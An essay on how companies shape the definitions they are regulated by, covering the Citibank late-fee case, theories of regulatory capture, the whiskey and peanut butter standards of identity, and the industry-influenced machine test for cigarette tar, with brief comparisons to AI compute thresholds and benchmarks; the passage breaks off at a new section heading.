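# How Companies Shape the Definitions They Are Judged By, from Food Labels to AI Evaluation

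## What a category definition does, and what counts as capturing one

A category definition is a rule for deciding whether a thing belongs to a class that carries legal duties, privileges or a protected name. A spirit must meet one before a distiller may sell it as whiskey, and a vehicle must meet one to count as a light truck under American fuel economy law. Since the early 2020s, lawmakers have been writing definitions for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies whose products sit near the boundary of a class have an interest in where it is set. They often help to set it by lobbying, supplying data, joining the committees that write the technical details, or suing. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have studied this for decades, and they usually call the worst outcome regulatory capture.

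*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), by the law professor James Kwak, describes a dispute over whether credit card late fees counted as "interest". In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank, alleging that its late fees broke California law. While the case was in the courts, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main federal regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Federal law required a national bank to follow only the interest rules of the state where its card business was based, and Citibank had put that business in South Dakota, which had favourable rules. Classing late fees as interest therefore freed Citibank from California's limits on them, although the fees themselves had not changed. Twenty-five states backed Smiley in the Supreme Court and fifteen backed the bank. The Court deferred to the OCC,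 while acknowledging that the agency seemed to have issued its rule because of the lawsuit.

### The parts of a definition

People can fight over at least five parts of a definition: the name, the boundary of the class, the test method, the threshold, and the right to revise any of these. The Smiley case was a fight over the name, since the dispute was about what to call a late fee, not how large it should be.

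A category's boundary determines what belongs to it, and officials can move that boundary without changing the text. A 1994 law on high-cost mortgages covered loans with certain terms, whatever kind of company made them. But the Federal Reserve declined to conduct consumer protection examinations of nonbank mortgage lenders, so the category it applied for inspections was narrower than the one Congress had written.

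The test method is the prescribed procedure that produces the number regulators use to judge a product. A cigarette's tar rating, for instance, depends on how the testing machine puffs. Kwak's financial example is net capital, which investment banks have to hold as a cushion against losses. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks calculate it with their own internal models, which gave them more room to borrow.

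A threshold is the value at which a duty, ban or safeguard begins to apply. Some thresholds clearly show who wanted them. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway (George Stigler, *The theory of economic regulation*, 1971).

Whoever holds the right to revise can reopen all the rest. The OCC used that right in the middle of a lawsuit, and again in 2003, when it proposed two rules that would let federal law override more state banking law. Anyone could comment, and the OCC received more than 2,700 letters. Leaving form letters aside, the vast majority opposed the proposal, including most respondents in every category except one group from the banking industry. The decision was the OCC's to make, and it kept the core of the proposal with some changes.

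Definitions for AI have the same parts under less familiar names. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers have set thresholds for it because they can count it, and they use it as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what a rule is really about, in this case danger. An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Evaluations and benchmarks are test methods, and they raise most of the same questions as the banks' capital models.

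### Why a small group can outweigh a large one

Explanations of who wins such fights usually start with Stigler's article. It argues that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and run for the industry's benefit. In Stigler's account, only the state has the power to coerce, and industries try to use that power for themselves. They may want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or fixed prices.

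Stigler explains why established firms often prefer a rule to a cash subsidy. American limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, while the industry would have been as well off with $2.5 billion in cash. But the existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery that opened to collect it, whereas a rule can shut newcomers out. A well-placed category definition can also shut them out, and it never appears in a government's budget.

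The public puts up with this because each person pays little. Spread over roughly 200 million Americans, $5 billion came to about $25 each. To resist, a citizen would have had to discover the cost, understand the quota system, find allies, and then vote for a representative who also held positions on schools, taxes and the armed forces. Few people would do all that for $25. The refiners had good reason to hire specialists and to remember how each legislator voted. Stigler argued that a legislator who refuses ten large industries makes ten determined opponents and gains little from the many people who each saved a little money. Category definitions should fit this pattern well, since a voter may notice a new tax but will hardly ever read the method for calculating net capital.

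The article's evidence is weaker than its reasoning. Stigler compared truck weight limits across 48 states and found that they were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where the average railway haul was long, so that trucks threatened the railways less. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states, and each extra hundred miles of average haul went with a limit nearly 2,900 pounds higher. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the pattern could also have an innocent explanation, since thinly populated states have long railway hauls and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. That explanation fits less well in Texas and Louisiana, where the limit depended on how many stations a truck served, because the number of stations doesn't affect how much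 a truck wears out the road.

Later events also went against the strong version of the thesis. Within a decade or so, Congress and the agencies had deregulated airlines and trucking, two of Stigler's main examples of industries protected by regulation, and American governments had imposed extensive environmental rules over industry's objections. The thesis still explains who starts with the advantage.

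### What an accuser has to show

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as what happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Under this definition, an accuser has to state the public interest specifically enough that the statement could be proved wrong, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. The accuser also needs evidence that the industry meant to cause the move and took steps that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss object to the way many writers apply the word to any rule that suits an industry. The industry's gain is "deeply insufficient" on its own, because an agency's drift, a mistake, a coincidence or a good policy could produce the same gain.

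Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with a famous letter. In 1892 Richard Olney, a prominent corporate lawyer, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. Olney expected the Commission, as it aged, to "take the business and railroad view of things". The letter proves only that one interested observer thought the railways could capture the Commission, though scholars have long quoted it as proof that they did.

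The public interest is difficult to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes the aims of the statute as one workable baseline, since Congress passed the statute, the President signed it, and the courts upheld it if anyone challenged it. This baseline suits category definitions fairly well because most of them are part of a law with a purpose, and one can ask whether a change to the definition serves that purpose. It is less useful when a law has several aims, and it doesn't help when a company has written a definition for its own internal policy.

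Under this test, capture is unproven in the late fee case. Citibank fought for the result and gained from it. But Kwak, a critic of financial deregulation, grants that the OCC may simply have read the statute that way, and that sparing banks from fifty different sets of fee limits could have lowered the cost of credit.

Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard will miss some real cases. They are not sure that even the Civil Aeronautics Board meets it, though Stigler noted that the Board had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Witnesses told Congress in 1975 that the Board served the airlines, but proof that the airlines' own actions caused its policy is still hard to find.

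They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the rule is worse than it should be, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped or replaced the rule. A definition with a loophole is usually a case of weak capture, unless most of the market uses the loophole.

### Influence without bribes

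Older theories explained capture by campaign money and promises of jobs. The law professor Wendy Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how it can happen even to officials who are determined to resist. When American agencies write a rule, they must consider everything that people submit, and no law limits how much anyone may submit. A well-funded participant can send letters, technical memoranda, comments on the draft, and petitions to reconsider the final text, all of which take staff time to read. Public-interest groups have to justify the expense of participating to donors, which gets harder as the subject gets more technical, and some give up halfway. The staff are left with a record that comes mostly from one side, which may also threaten to sue. Wagner writes that some staff may be relieved to let the industry draft the rule.

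Test methods look especially open to this, since they consist of little except technical detail.

Wagner also claims that information capture can happen when nobody is trying to manipulate anything, which is hard to reconcile with Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent. Suppose a company files thousands of pages because its engineers are thorough, and everyone else drops out. The rule may favor the company as much as it would have if the company had set out to overwhelm the other participants. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition this isn't capture, but it is still a good reason to distrust the rule. Anyone who wants to repair the rule will learn more from asking who was still taking part at the end than from asking what the company intended.

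Kwak argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, look up to, or know socially, and calls the result cultural capture. The support comes largely from laboratory experiments. People sorted into arbitrary groups give more money to their own group, and players labeled "star" after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, got better offers in a bargaining game. Outside the laboratory, Kwak counts 148 former employees of financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. In a story from 2010, a bank executive mistook someone at a meeting for a member of the new consumer protection bureau. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who turned out to work for another bank regulator.

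An official's outlook can determine which name for something seems natural. Kwak suggests that an official who identifies as a steward of efficient markets will be more open to the argument that a late fee is a kind of interest than one who identifies as a defender of ordinary customers, even if both want the same good for the public. It is unclear whether this has decided any actual rule. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) fully concedes that the effect is hard to isolate, because every regulatory decision has several sufficient causes. It is a reasonable guess that findings from an experiment in which strangers divided money also apply to officials in a federal agency.

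### Why firms take part anyway

To write a good definition, an agency needs people who know how the product is made, which measurements are repeatable, and how a manufacturer could later change the product to avoid the definition. In many technical fields, most of these people work for the companies. An agency that excludes them may write a definition that covers harmless products and misses dangerous ones, or that requires a test that gives different results in different laboratories.

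*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty, 2017) presents a formal model of a field where this dependence is severe. In the model, the firm knows what each policy would do, and the agency can learn about it only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. In that situation, an agency that keeps its distance from the industry loses its only source of knowledge.

Industry's approval of a definition is also poor evidence of wrongdoing, because firms would like both sound definitions and captured ones. A company that makes an honest product will often welcome a sound definition because it drives out cheats and its steady wording lets the company plan. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's more general point that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

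All this is a stronger case for asking firms for advice than for letting them choose the definition. A company chemist may know better than anyone how to measure a residue in food and still have no special standing to decide how much of it people should have to eat. Expertise is therefore a better reason to let firms choose test methods than thresholds, and even for test methods, somebody outside the firm must be able to check the work. The SEC's bargain with the investment banks failed for lack of such checking. The banks presumably understood their own positions best, and the SEC gained new powers of oversight in return for accepting their models. By Kwak's account, those powers "went essentially unused", and the banks entered the crisis that began in 2007 with capital figures from their own models.

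### Loosening and tightening

Stigler described firms that wanted more regulation because it would keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture and distinguish it from corrosive capture, in which firms make a rule weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. They think most of the plausible cases of recent decades are corrosive. Looser rules cut costs for nearly every firm in an industry, so the firms can easily agree to ask for them, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others.

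If membership of a category brings duties, a firm wants its own product outside and may be content to see its rivals' products inside. If membership brings a privilege or a protected name, the firm wants the reverse. Narrowing a category can therefore free a firm from duties in one industry and shut out its rivals in another. Citibank benefited from a wider definition of "interest" because that category carried a privilege. Butter producers, in one of Stigler's examples, wanted to suppress margarine. Rules can also divide firms by date. Carrigan and Coglianese note that a grandfather clause, which exempts firms already in business from a new requirement, raises the relative costs of every firm that comes later.

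Barriers are hard to identify from the outside. The economist Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the federal cotton dust standard once they complied with it, and inferred that they now valued the cost it imposed on newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, broad public support, or the difficulty of changing any American rule could equally explain why the firms stopped asking. Much of the public discussion of capture in AI has been about barriers, but most of the policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) were more worried about weak rules or none.

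The right remedy for capture depends on what kind it is. Stigler's followers tended to recommend deregulation, which makes sense if incumbents are using a rule to keep rivals out. But if they have loosened a definition until it no longer covers their products, repeal gives them the rest of what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss suggest that strong corrosive capture may require replacing the whole framework with a binding one.

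## Fights over the names whiskey and peanut butter, 1906–1970

The fight over the word "whiskey" is one of the oldest American cases in which companies were accused of shaping regulation to keep new competitors out. Critics make the same accusation against today's leading AI companies.

### Two products with one name

By 1900 American companies made whiskey in two different ways. Straight-whiskey distillers aged new spirit in oak barrels for years, in warehouses that the government supervised under the Bottled-in-Bond Act of 1897. Rectifiers flavored unaged spirit to taste like straight whiskey. This saved them the substantial cost of barrel aging, according to the Cato Institute (2023), a free-market think tank. Blends fell between the two, mixing aged whiskey with neutral spirit, which is alcohol distilled until it has almost no taste.

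Sellers commonly drew whiskey from large barrels, so drinkers had little way of knowing which kind they were getting or whether someone had diluted it.

After the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, a seller who put the wrong name on a food or drink could be breaking federal law. But Congress had not given officials any power to set food standards, as the FDA historian Suzanne Junod notes in *Food Standards and the Peanut Butter & Jelly Sandwich* (2000). The act didn't define whiskey either, so somebody still had to decide what it was, and that decision would determine whether a rectifier's existing labels were legal.

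Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture, was the Act's best-known champion. According to *The Oxford Companion to Spirits and Cocktails*, he wanted to reserve the name "whiskey" for spirit and water aged in oak, and to make everyone else print "imitation whisky" on the label. Bourbon Veach's *Harvey W. Wiley* (2025) traces this view to the Pharmacopoeia of the United States, a reference book of medicines, whose definition left out blended and rectified products. In 1907 the Attorney General, Charles Bonaparte, largely adopted Wiley's view, and President Theodore Roosevelt approved it. The word "imitation" would put off most customers, and the rectifiers fought back.

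Roosevelt's successor, William Howard Taft, reopened the question and decided it in December 1909. He reasoned that the trade had long used "whiskey" for spirit distilled from grain, aged or not. Only distillers who aged their product could print "straight whiskey". Those who mixed it with neutral spirit could print "blended whiskey", and rectifiers who used only neutral spirit from grain could again print "whiskey" if the label disclosed what it was made from. Modern straight whiskey still follows Wiley's definition.

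### Whether the purity law served the distillers

Historians usually cast Wiley as the consumer's champion and the Whiskey Trust, a combination of large spirit producers, as the villain. *Wiley and the Whiskey Industry* (High and Coppin, 2012) disputes this using Wiley's own correspondence. Their later book, *The Politics of Purity*, goes further and presents Wiley as a bureaucrat who was secretly allied with firms that stood to gain from regulation and who expected the law to enlarge the Bureau of Chemistry. Some evidence outside the letters supports this account. Straight-whiskey producers secretly helped pay for a pure-food exhibit in St. Louis, and the blenders were angry when they found out, according to the Daily Beast's *How Upton Sinclair's The Jungle Kickstarted American Food Protection Laws*.

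Junod identifies two aims of the statute against which to judge the definition, protection from danger to health and protection from fraud.

The evidence that the rectifiers' whiskey harmed health was weak. *Straight Whiskey and Dirty Politics*, published by Econlib, another free-market outlet, reports that a keyword search found few deaths linked to whiskey between 1850 and 1906. The worst incident, which killed 22 people at a New York saloon in 1900, involved mislabeled wood alcohol, which was not an ingredient in any whiskey recipe. A keyword search would miss slow poisoning and deaths that people blamed on something else. Wiley's own admission is stronger evidence for the rectifiers. Under questioning, he conceded that their ingredients were not inherently harmful and said he objected to them because they were not natural.

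Wiley had a stronger case on fraud, since a customer who paid for aged whiskey and got flavored spirit lost money even if the spirit was harmless. In *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law*, he wrote that the rectifiers' "whole business was founded on fraud", which is too strong, because a blend sold openly as a blend cheats nobody. But the distillers had clearly been worried about imitation. The Cato Institute's *Straight Whiskey, Bad Regulation* reports that they had spent money on brand names, exclusive dealers, sealed bottles, and flavors that were hard to copy, all to prove their whiskey was genuine. The article treats this spending as evidence that the distillers could show quality without the law, and so wanted it for another reason. The spending could equally be a sign of how much imitation there was.

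A rule that made rectifiers disclose what they sold therefore served the purpose of the Act. High and Coppin's case is strongest on the word "imitation", which is much harder to defend on that ground. "Blended whiskey" gave buyers most of the information that mattered without disparaging the product. Requiring "imitation" instead benefited the distillers a good deal and everyone else very little.

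The argument is weaker on causation. When Senator Heyburn brought a food and drug bill before the full Senate in January 1905, Wiley was among those who suggested concessions, including some to the rectifiers, and Heyburn refused. A loyal agent of the distillers would have been unlikely to suggest these concessions, though someone who badly wanted any law might have. Wiley also had a bureau to build and strong opinions about natural food, and either could have led him to the same definition without any letters from Kentucky. *The Strategic Use of Public Policy* (Wood, 2012) shows that many food and drug manufacturers, not only the distillers, had substantial interests in a federal law and worked for one.

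The distillers' intent and actions are fairly well documented, and they plausibly influenced the wording of the whiskey definition, but the evidence is too weak to show that they produced the Act itself. Their advantage was short-lived because their rivals were rich and organized enough to get a second decision from the next president.

### A recipe with legal force

Makers of other foods could avoid such disputes because the 1906 Act let them sell a product under its own distinctive name. Bred-Spred, which looked like jam but contained much less fruit, stayed on sale this way. In 1938 Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the successor to Wiley's bureau, to write standards of identity.

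A standard of identity is a legal recipe attached to a food's ordinary name. It lists the ingredients a food must or may contain, usually with limits on the amounts, and a manufacturer who departs from it loses the right to the name. Congress wanted these standards to promote "honesty and fair dealing in the interest of consumers". *When does it stop being peanut butter?* (Boyce, 2016), a history based on the FDA's archives, reports that officials often started from cookbooks when they wrote the early standards for foods such as jam, chocolate and butter. If manufacturers objected to a standard, the FDA had to hold a hearing much like a trial, with cross-examination of witnesses, and base its decision on the hearing record.

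Peanut butter had no standard in 1958, when Procter & Gamble launched Jif. The FDA's investigators put Jif's peanut content at 75 percent. Much of the rest was oil from other plants, treated with hydrogen to make it firmer at room temperature. A little of this hydrogenated oil stops the peanuts' own oil from separating and makes the product easier to spread. The FDA decided that Jif was "not entitled to the name 'peanut butter'", and on July 2, 1959 it proposed a standard requiring at least 95 percent peanuts.

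Nearly every manufacturer fell short of that. The Peanut Butter Manufacturers Association opposed any standard in 1959, although some of its members wanted one, and it later asked for a minimum of 87 percent. The FDA lowered the minimum to 90 percent in November 1961, but suspended that version the following February after firms objected. It proposed another revision in 1964, made it final in July 1965, and suspended it that September to hold a hearing.

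The 87 percent figure that the association put forward for the industry was the recipe of its two biggest brands. The agency's staff had found that the two largest manufacturers were pressing hardest for it: Corn Products Company, which made Skippy, and Derby Foods, which made Peter Pan. *Peanut Butter, Definition and Standard of Identity* (1968), the FDA's final order, cites surveys from 1963 and 1965 in which most of the manufacturers who supplied data made only peanut butter with at least 90 percent peanuts.

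### When peanut oil stops being peanut

The percentage got most of the public attention, but the firms also fought over what counted as peanut. The lawyers Richard Merrill and Earl Collier traced this dispute in a 1974 article, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Regulatory Policy and Administrative Law*.

Corn Products made Skippy by a patented process that squeezed oil out of peanuts, refined and partly hydrogenated it, and put it back. The finished product was 87 percent peanuts, or 90 percent if the returned oil counted as peanut. The 1961 version of the standard counted that oil and allowed no hydrogenated oil from any other plant, which suited Corn Products well. Procter & Gamble's Jif contained cottonseed and rapeseed oil, so it would have failed the standard regardless of its peanut content.

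Procter & Gamble replied that refining and hydrogenation leave all these oils practically the same, so it made no sense to allow one and forbid the others. It also disliked a later requirement to name each oil on the label, mainly because its marketing staff feared what customers would think of rapeseed. Corn Products had to argue the opposite, that peanut oil was still recognizably peanut after treatment, because otherwise the oil in Skippy would count as another additive and Skippy would fall below the minimum peanut content.

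In 1965 the FDA tried a compromise that allowed hydrogenated oils other than peanut oil, up to 3 percent of the product. By then Procter & Gamble had raised Jif's peanut content to 90 percent, but Jif still exceeded the limit on other oils. The final order of July 24, 1968 removed that limit and let labels refer simply to hydrogenated vegetable oils. The Commissioner had accepted that processing destroys peanut oil's flavor and leaves the same bland material as any other oil. The order meant that Jif, which had provoked the standard, met the legal definition of peanut butter while the two leading brands did not.

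This makes the case look more like the whiskey fight than the usual story of a regulator against an industry. Procter & Gamble got a definition that fitted its product and excluded its main competitors, using an argument about chemistry that seems to have been correct. The casebook's editors warn that Merrill and Collier write from the perspective of a food company lawyer and that their account leaves out consumers.

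### The hearing and the appeal

Testimony ran from November 1, 1965 to March 15, 1966, and the transcript filled 7,736 pages. The most persistent consumer at the hearing was Ruth Desmond, co-founder of the Federation of Homemakers, who took part without a lawyer. She asked for 95 percent peanuts and joked to the press that this ought to get her 90. Before the hearing opened, Procter & Gamble's counsel suggested separating the technical matters from the consumer ones. Desmond objected, and the hearing examiner let the Federation stay for everything and cross-examine witnesses. If the suggestion had succeeded, the companies would have had the discussion of oils almost to themselves, and much of the outcome depended on that discussion. The episode closely fits Wagner's account of how technical detail drives out everyone but industry.

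Frederick Stare, a Harvard nutritionist, testified that it made no nutritional difference whether peanut butter was 97 percent peanuts or 75 percent. This didn't damage the FDA's case, because the case rested on what buyers thought they were getting. Benjamin Gutterman, an official in the agency's Bureau of Foods, accepted that a product with fewer peanuts was not necessarily bad, but held that consumers did not expect it to be sold as peanut butter.

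The Commissioner justified requiring 90 percent peanuts by working out what a manufacturer needed to add. About 3 percent hydrogenated oil would keep the product stable and spreadable, 5 percent sweetener was satisfactory, and salt usually made up 1 or 2 percent. Skippy's maker said it needed about 8.5 percent hydrogenated oil, and Peter Pan's said it needed about 9 percent dextrose, a sugar less sweet than table sugar. The companies' earlier products weakened both claims. Peter Pan had once contained 5 percent dextrose, 3 percent stabilizer and 1.7 percent salt, a total of 9.7 percent, and its parent company, Swift, had thought that version better than Skippy. Many of the firms that made peanut butter with 87 percent peanuts or less had also made hundreds of millions of pounds of it with at least 90 percent.

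These findings show that firms could meet a 90 percent minimum and still sell a product people liked, but not that 89 percent would have been wrong. Any exact figure would have been partly a choice, and the companies' best hope on appeal was to persuade judges that the FDA's choice was unreasonable.

The federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided *Corn Products Company v. Department of Health, Education and Welfare* on May 14, 1970, and refused to rehear it in June. The judges had to ask whether substantial evidence supported the Commissioner's findings and whether the rule was reasonable, not which percentage was best, and they upheld the FDA on both points. The standard shut out the two best-selling brands, but the court held that excluding the leading producers "does not make the regulation unreasonable", and earlier standards had excluded products too. Merrill and Collier thought this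 ignored that consumers had known Skippy and Peter Pan as peanut butter for over thirty years. But if sales determined what a food's name meant, a company with a large enough market share could change that meaning by changing its recipe.

Both brands could stay on the market as peanut butter if their makers added more peanuts. Going from 87 to 90 percent meant about half an ounce more in a one-pound jar. The rectifiers had faced a much harsher choice in 1907, because no small recipe change could turn unaged spirit into aged whiskey.

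### What the firms gained from eleven years

Almost eleven years passed between the first proposal and the court's decision. The FDA suspended its standard each time firms objected, so during those years a company could sell a product with 87 percent peanuts, or fewer, as peanut butter. None of the histories puts a dollar value on the delay, but every hundred million pounds sold at 87 percent instead of 90 contained three million pounds fewer peanuts, and the final order describes some of the substitutes as cheaper than peanuts. The 1907 ruling against whiskey rectifiers, by contrast, stayed in force while they waited for a better one, so they had good reason to want a quick decision.

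Delay also changed the facts the FDA had to judge. Its surveys in 1960, 1963 and 1965 confirmed that some manufacturers were reducing the share of peanuts in their peanut butter. According to the final order, some firms raised added ingredients above 10 percent only after their association had asked for a 13 percent limit. They could then complain that the proposed standard excluded products already on the market.

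During the hearing, Desmond raised another danger by asking a producer whether the delay would "accustom" more consumers to a lower peanut content. The examiner called this a "significant question". The American Home Economics Association had supported 95 percent in 1959. In February 1966 the manufacturers' lawyer submitted a 1965 letter in which the association supported 87 percent and praised the new kind of peanut butter for being smooth and slow to go rancid. The association may have come to like a better product. But because the FDA's standard was meant to reflect what consumers expected, the companies could use any habit consumers formed during the delay as evidence.

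The FDA also caused some of the delay, taking nearly 21 months after the hearing to publish its tentative findings. The companies did not win a lower percentage in the years after 1961. The FDA's *Food Standard Innovations* calls the result "not a sweet victory", because the case convinced many people that legal recipes were not worth the trouble. In 1971 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, reported in *Rulemaking on a Record by the Food and Drug Administration* that observers generally thought such hearings had "worked poorly". During the 1970s the FDA relied more on ingredient and nutrition labels, which left manufacturers freer to change their recipes. Boyce points out that this change also took away the kind of hearing in which someone like Desmond could question an expert witness.

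The peanut butter standard remained in force after the policy that produced it ended. In 1994, when the makers of Skippy, Jif and Peter Pan brought out lower-fat versions, the FDA told them to call the products "spreads" or petition for a new definition.

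## The machine test for cigarette tar, from 1967

The amount of tar in a cigarette's smoke depends on how hard and how often someone puffs, so chemists can't find one fixed amount, as they could for the peanuts in a jar of Jif. Anyone comparing brands has to pick one way of smoking and apply it to all of them, and that choice can change the result severalfold.

### How the machine smokes a cigarette

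In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, told cigarette companies that they could generally state their brands' tar and nicotine yields if tests by one particular method supported the figures. It published the method the next year. *A proposed cigarette emissions topography protocol reflecting smokers’ natural environment use behavior* (Hensel and Robinson, 2022) describes the test. Once a minute, a motor-driven syringe draws 35 milliliters (ml) of smoke from a lit cigarette over two seconds. A glass-fiber pad traps the particles in the smoke. Technicians weigh the trapped material and subtract the water and nicotine to get the cigarette's tar. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, has a nearly identical method, and Europeans call the test the ISO method.

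The machine leaves the filter uncovered, which turned out to be the test's main weakness. The paper around most filters has tiny holes, and when the machine draws, fresh air enters through them and dilutes the smoke. At 50 percent ventilation, half of each 35 ml puff is fresh air, so the machine pulls only 17.5 ml through the burning tobacco. The tar reading falls, although the tobacco is the same. A manufacturer can therefore design a cigarette for the test, much as an AI developer can tune a model to a benchmark.

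A person smoking the same cigarette wants a certain dose of nicotine. If the smoke is too thin, they take bigger puffs or more of them, smoke more cigarettes, or cover the holes with their lips or fingers, often without knowing it. Tobacco companies called this "smoker compensation", according to Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the … Institute of Medicine Report*. Tar comes with the nicotine, so a smoker who makes up the missing nicotine also takes in more tar.

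Health Canada, the Canadian health ministry, wrote a more intense method. Its machine also takes two-second puffs, but it draws 55 ml every 30 seconds with all the holes blocked. That comes to 110 ml a minute, a little over three times the ISO machine's 35 ml. If the filter has 50 percent ventilation, the ISO machine pulls only 17.5 ml a minute through the tobacco, and the Canadian machine pulls more than six times as much. At 80 percent ventilation, the ISO figure falls to 7 ml, and the Canadian machine pulls nearly sixteen times as much. Tar per cigarette rises by less than this, because a cigarette smoked so hard burns out sooner. But this widening gap is why the brands with the lowest official readings show the largest jump when a laboratory blocks the holes.

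Winnall, Haynes and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, tested 24 varieties from eight Australian brands by both the ISO and Canadian methods. All but one had ventilated filters. Under the ISO method, varieties with more ventilation tended to have lower readings for tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. That relationship disappeared under the Canadian method, where only the length of the tobacco column predicted the yields and the average tar reading was more than twice as high.

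The Canadian method is still only an approximation. Hensel and Robinson analyzed a week of smoking by 26 people who carried a device that recorded every puff, 8,250 in all. The average puff was 55 ml, almost exactly the Canadian figure. But puffs varied so much in length and strength that Hensel and Robinson consider all the existing methods unrealistic, and they propose testing each brand under thirteen different conditions. Blocking every hole is also extreme, since many smokers probably cover only some. These problems do little to justify the ISO method, which uses puffs far smaller than the average smoker's and leaves every hole open.

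### What smokers got from light brands

From the 1960s, many scientists and smokers believed that cigarettes with low machine readings would do less harm. Companies sold them as "light", "mild" or "ultra-light". Tan and colleagues conclude that the switch to these brands did not benefit public health.

The test may have done some harm. In 1950 American doctors saw one case of adenocarcinoma, a cancer that often grows in the outer parts of the lung, for every 18 cases of squamous cell carcinoma. By 2010 adenocarcinoma was more common than squamous cell carcinoma in both sexes. Everaert, Schoeters and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting public health and the environment*, attribute much of this change to ventilated filters. Smokers inhale the diluted smoke more deeply, and ventilated cigarettes burn in a way that produces more of certain carcinogens. In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that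 changes in cigarette design had caused the rise, but found only suggestive evidence that the filter holes in particular were responsible.

### The companies' own files

Much of what outsiders know about the test's history comes from the many internal documents that became public through Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco companies and the companies' later settlement with other states. Bialous and Yach, who both worked with the World Health Organization's Tobacco Free Initiative, searched these documents for evidence of industry influence, using terms such as "ISO", "Barclay" and "compensation and machine smoking". They reported their findings in 2001 in *How the tobacco industry determines the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards*.

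British American Tobacco (BAT) sold Barclay as an ultra-light cigarette with 1 milligram (mg) of tar. Four channels along the sides of its filter let in fresh air. The test machine left them open, but a smoker's lips inevitably blocked some of them. When a laboratory blocked the channels, the reading rose to 5 mg. Philip Morris protested that the standard method was unsuitable for such a filter. BAT replied that people got more tar from all ventilated cigarettes than the machine measured, and that a larger difference was no reason to treat Barclay separately. The companies argued about this at ISO meetings in Paris, Turkey and China between 1985 and 1988. In 1989 they agreed that the industry would develop a new test for channel filters without changing the measurements of conventional ones.

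Philip Morris had a good case against Barclay. BAT replied with an equally good case against the whole test, but neither company had any reason to pursue that broader case.

The job of developing the new test went to CORESTA, the Cooperation Centre for Scientific Research Relative to Tobacco, which began in 1955 as a research organization for the industry's chemists. ISO's tobacco committee officially set the international standards, but it almost always referred the technical work to CORESTA. CORESTA's members did the research, ran the trials between laboratories, and sent back a finished method, which the committee usually approved with little change. The committee's chair had worked for Imperial Tobacco and was credited with inventing a type of ventilated filter.

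J. B. Boder, who worked for Philip Morris in Europe, wrote to a senior manager in 1993 that the industry controlled CORESTA completely and made up about 80 percent of the ISO committee. Boder's advice was to "do all the technical work within CORESTA" and then get ISO to endorse it. Attendance at the committee's 1995 meeting in South Africa roughly fits this description. Of the 52 people present, seven said they represented a national standards body and two came from the committee's secretariat. The other 43 did not necessarily work for tobacco companies, but Bialous and Yach report that most people involved in the committee's work represented the industry.

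By 1996, government laboratories were asking for a larger role, and ISO supported them. According to CORESTA's minutes, it planned to settle the method for roll-your-own tobacco first and then invite outside laboratories to help validate it. A laboratory that joins at that stage can check whether a machine gives the same result twice, but it is too late to question the method itself, such as whether the machine should cover the filter's ventilation holes.

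Philip Morris had another reason to work through ISO. In a 1990 document, the company complained that national officials often lacked technical knowledge and that anti-smoking groups made local debates emotional, whereas governments would often accept a "precooked" proposal from a credible international body without changes. Lawmakers in many fields, now including AI, rely on private committees for expertise that governments lack, and in cigarette testing CORESTA had nearly all of that expertise.

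The most damaging document is a 1993 memo by M. Bourlas of Philip Morris about how the company prepared for a European limit of 15 mg of tar per cigarette. The Marlboro sold in Europe measured about 15.5 mg. Bourlas explained that the company had seen the limit coming as early as 1988 and had assembled a team from 23 markets to harmonize the testing methods then in use. The resulting ISO method gave readings about 1 mg lower at that level, so Marlboro came out at about 14.5 mg even though, Bourlas wrote, "no product change ever took place."

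The tar case comes closer than the whiskey or peanut butter cases to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for finding capture, because a company manager described the aim, the action and the result. But this is one manager's account, and Bourlas may have exaggerated the company's part in a process that involved many laboratories.

### A ranking that people read as a safety rating

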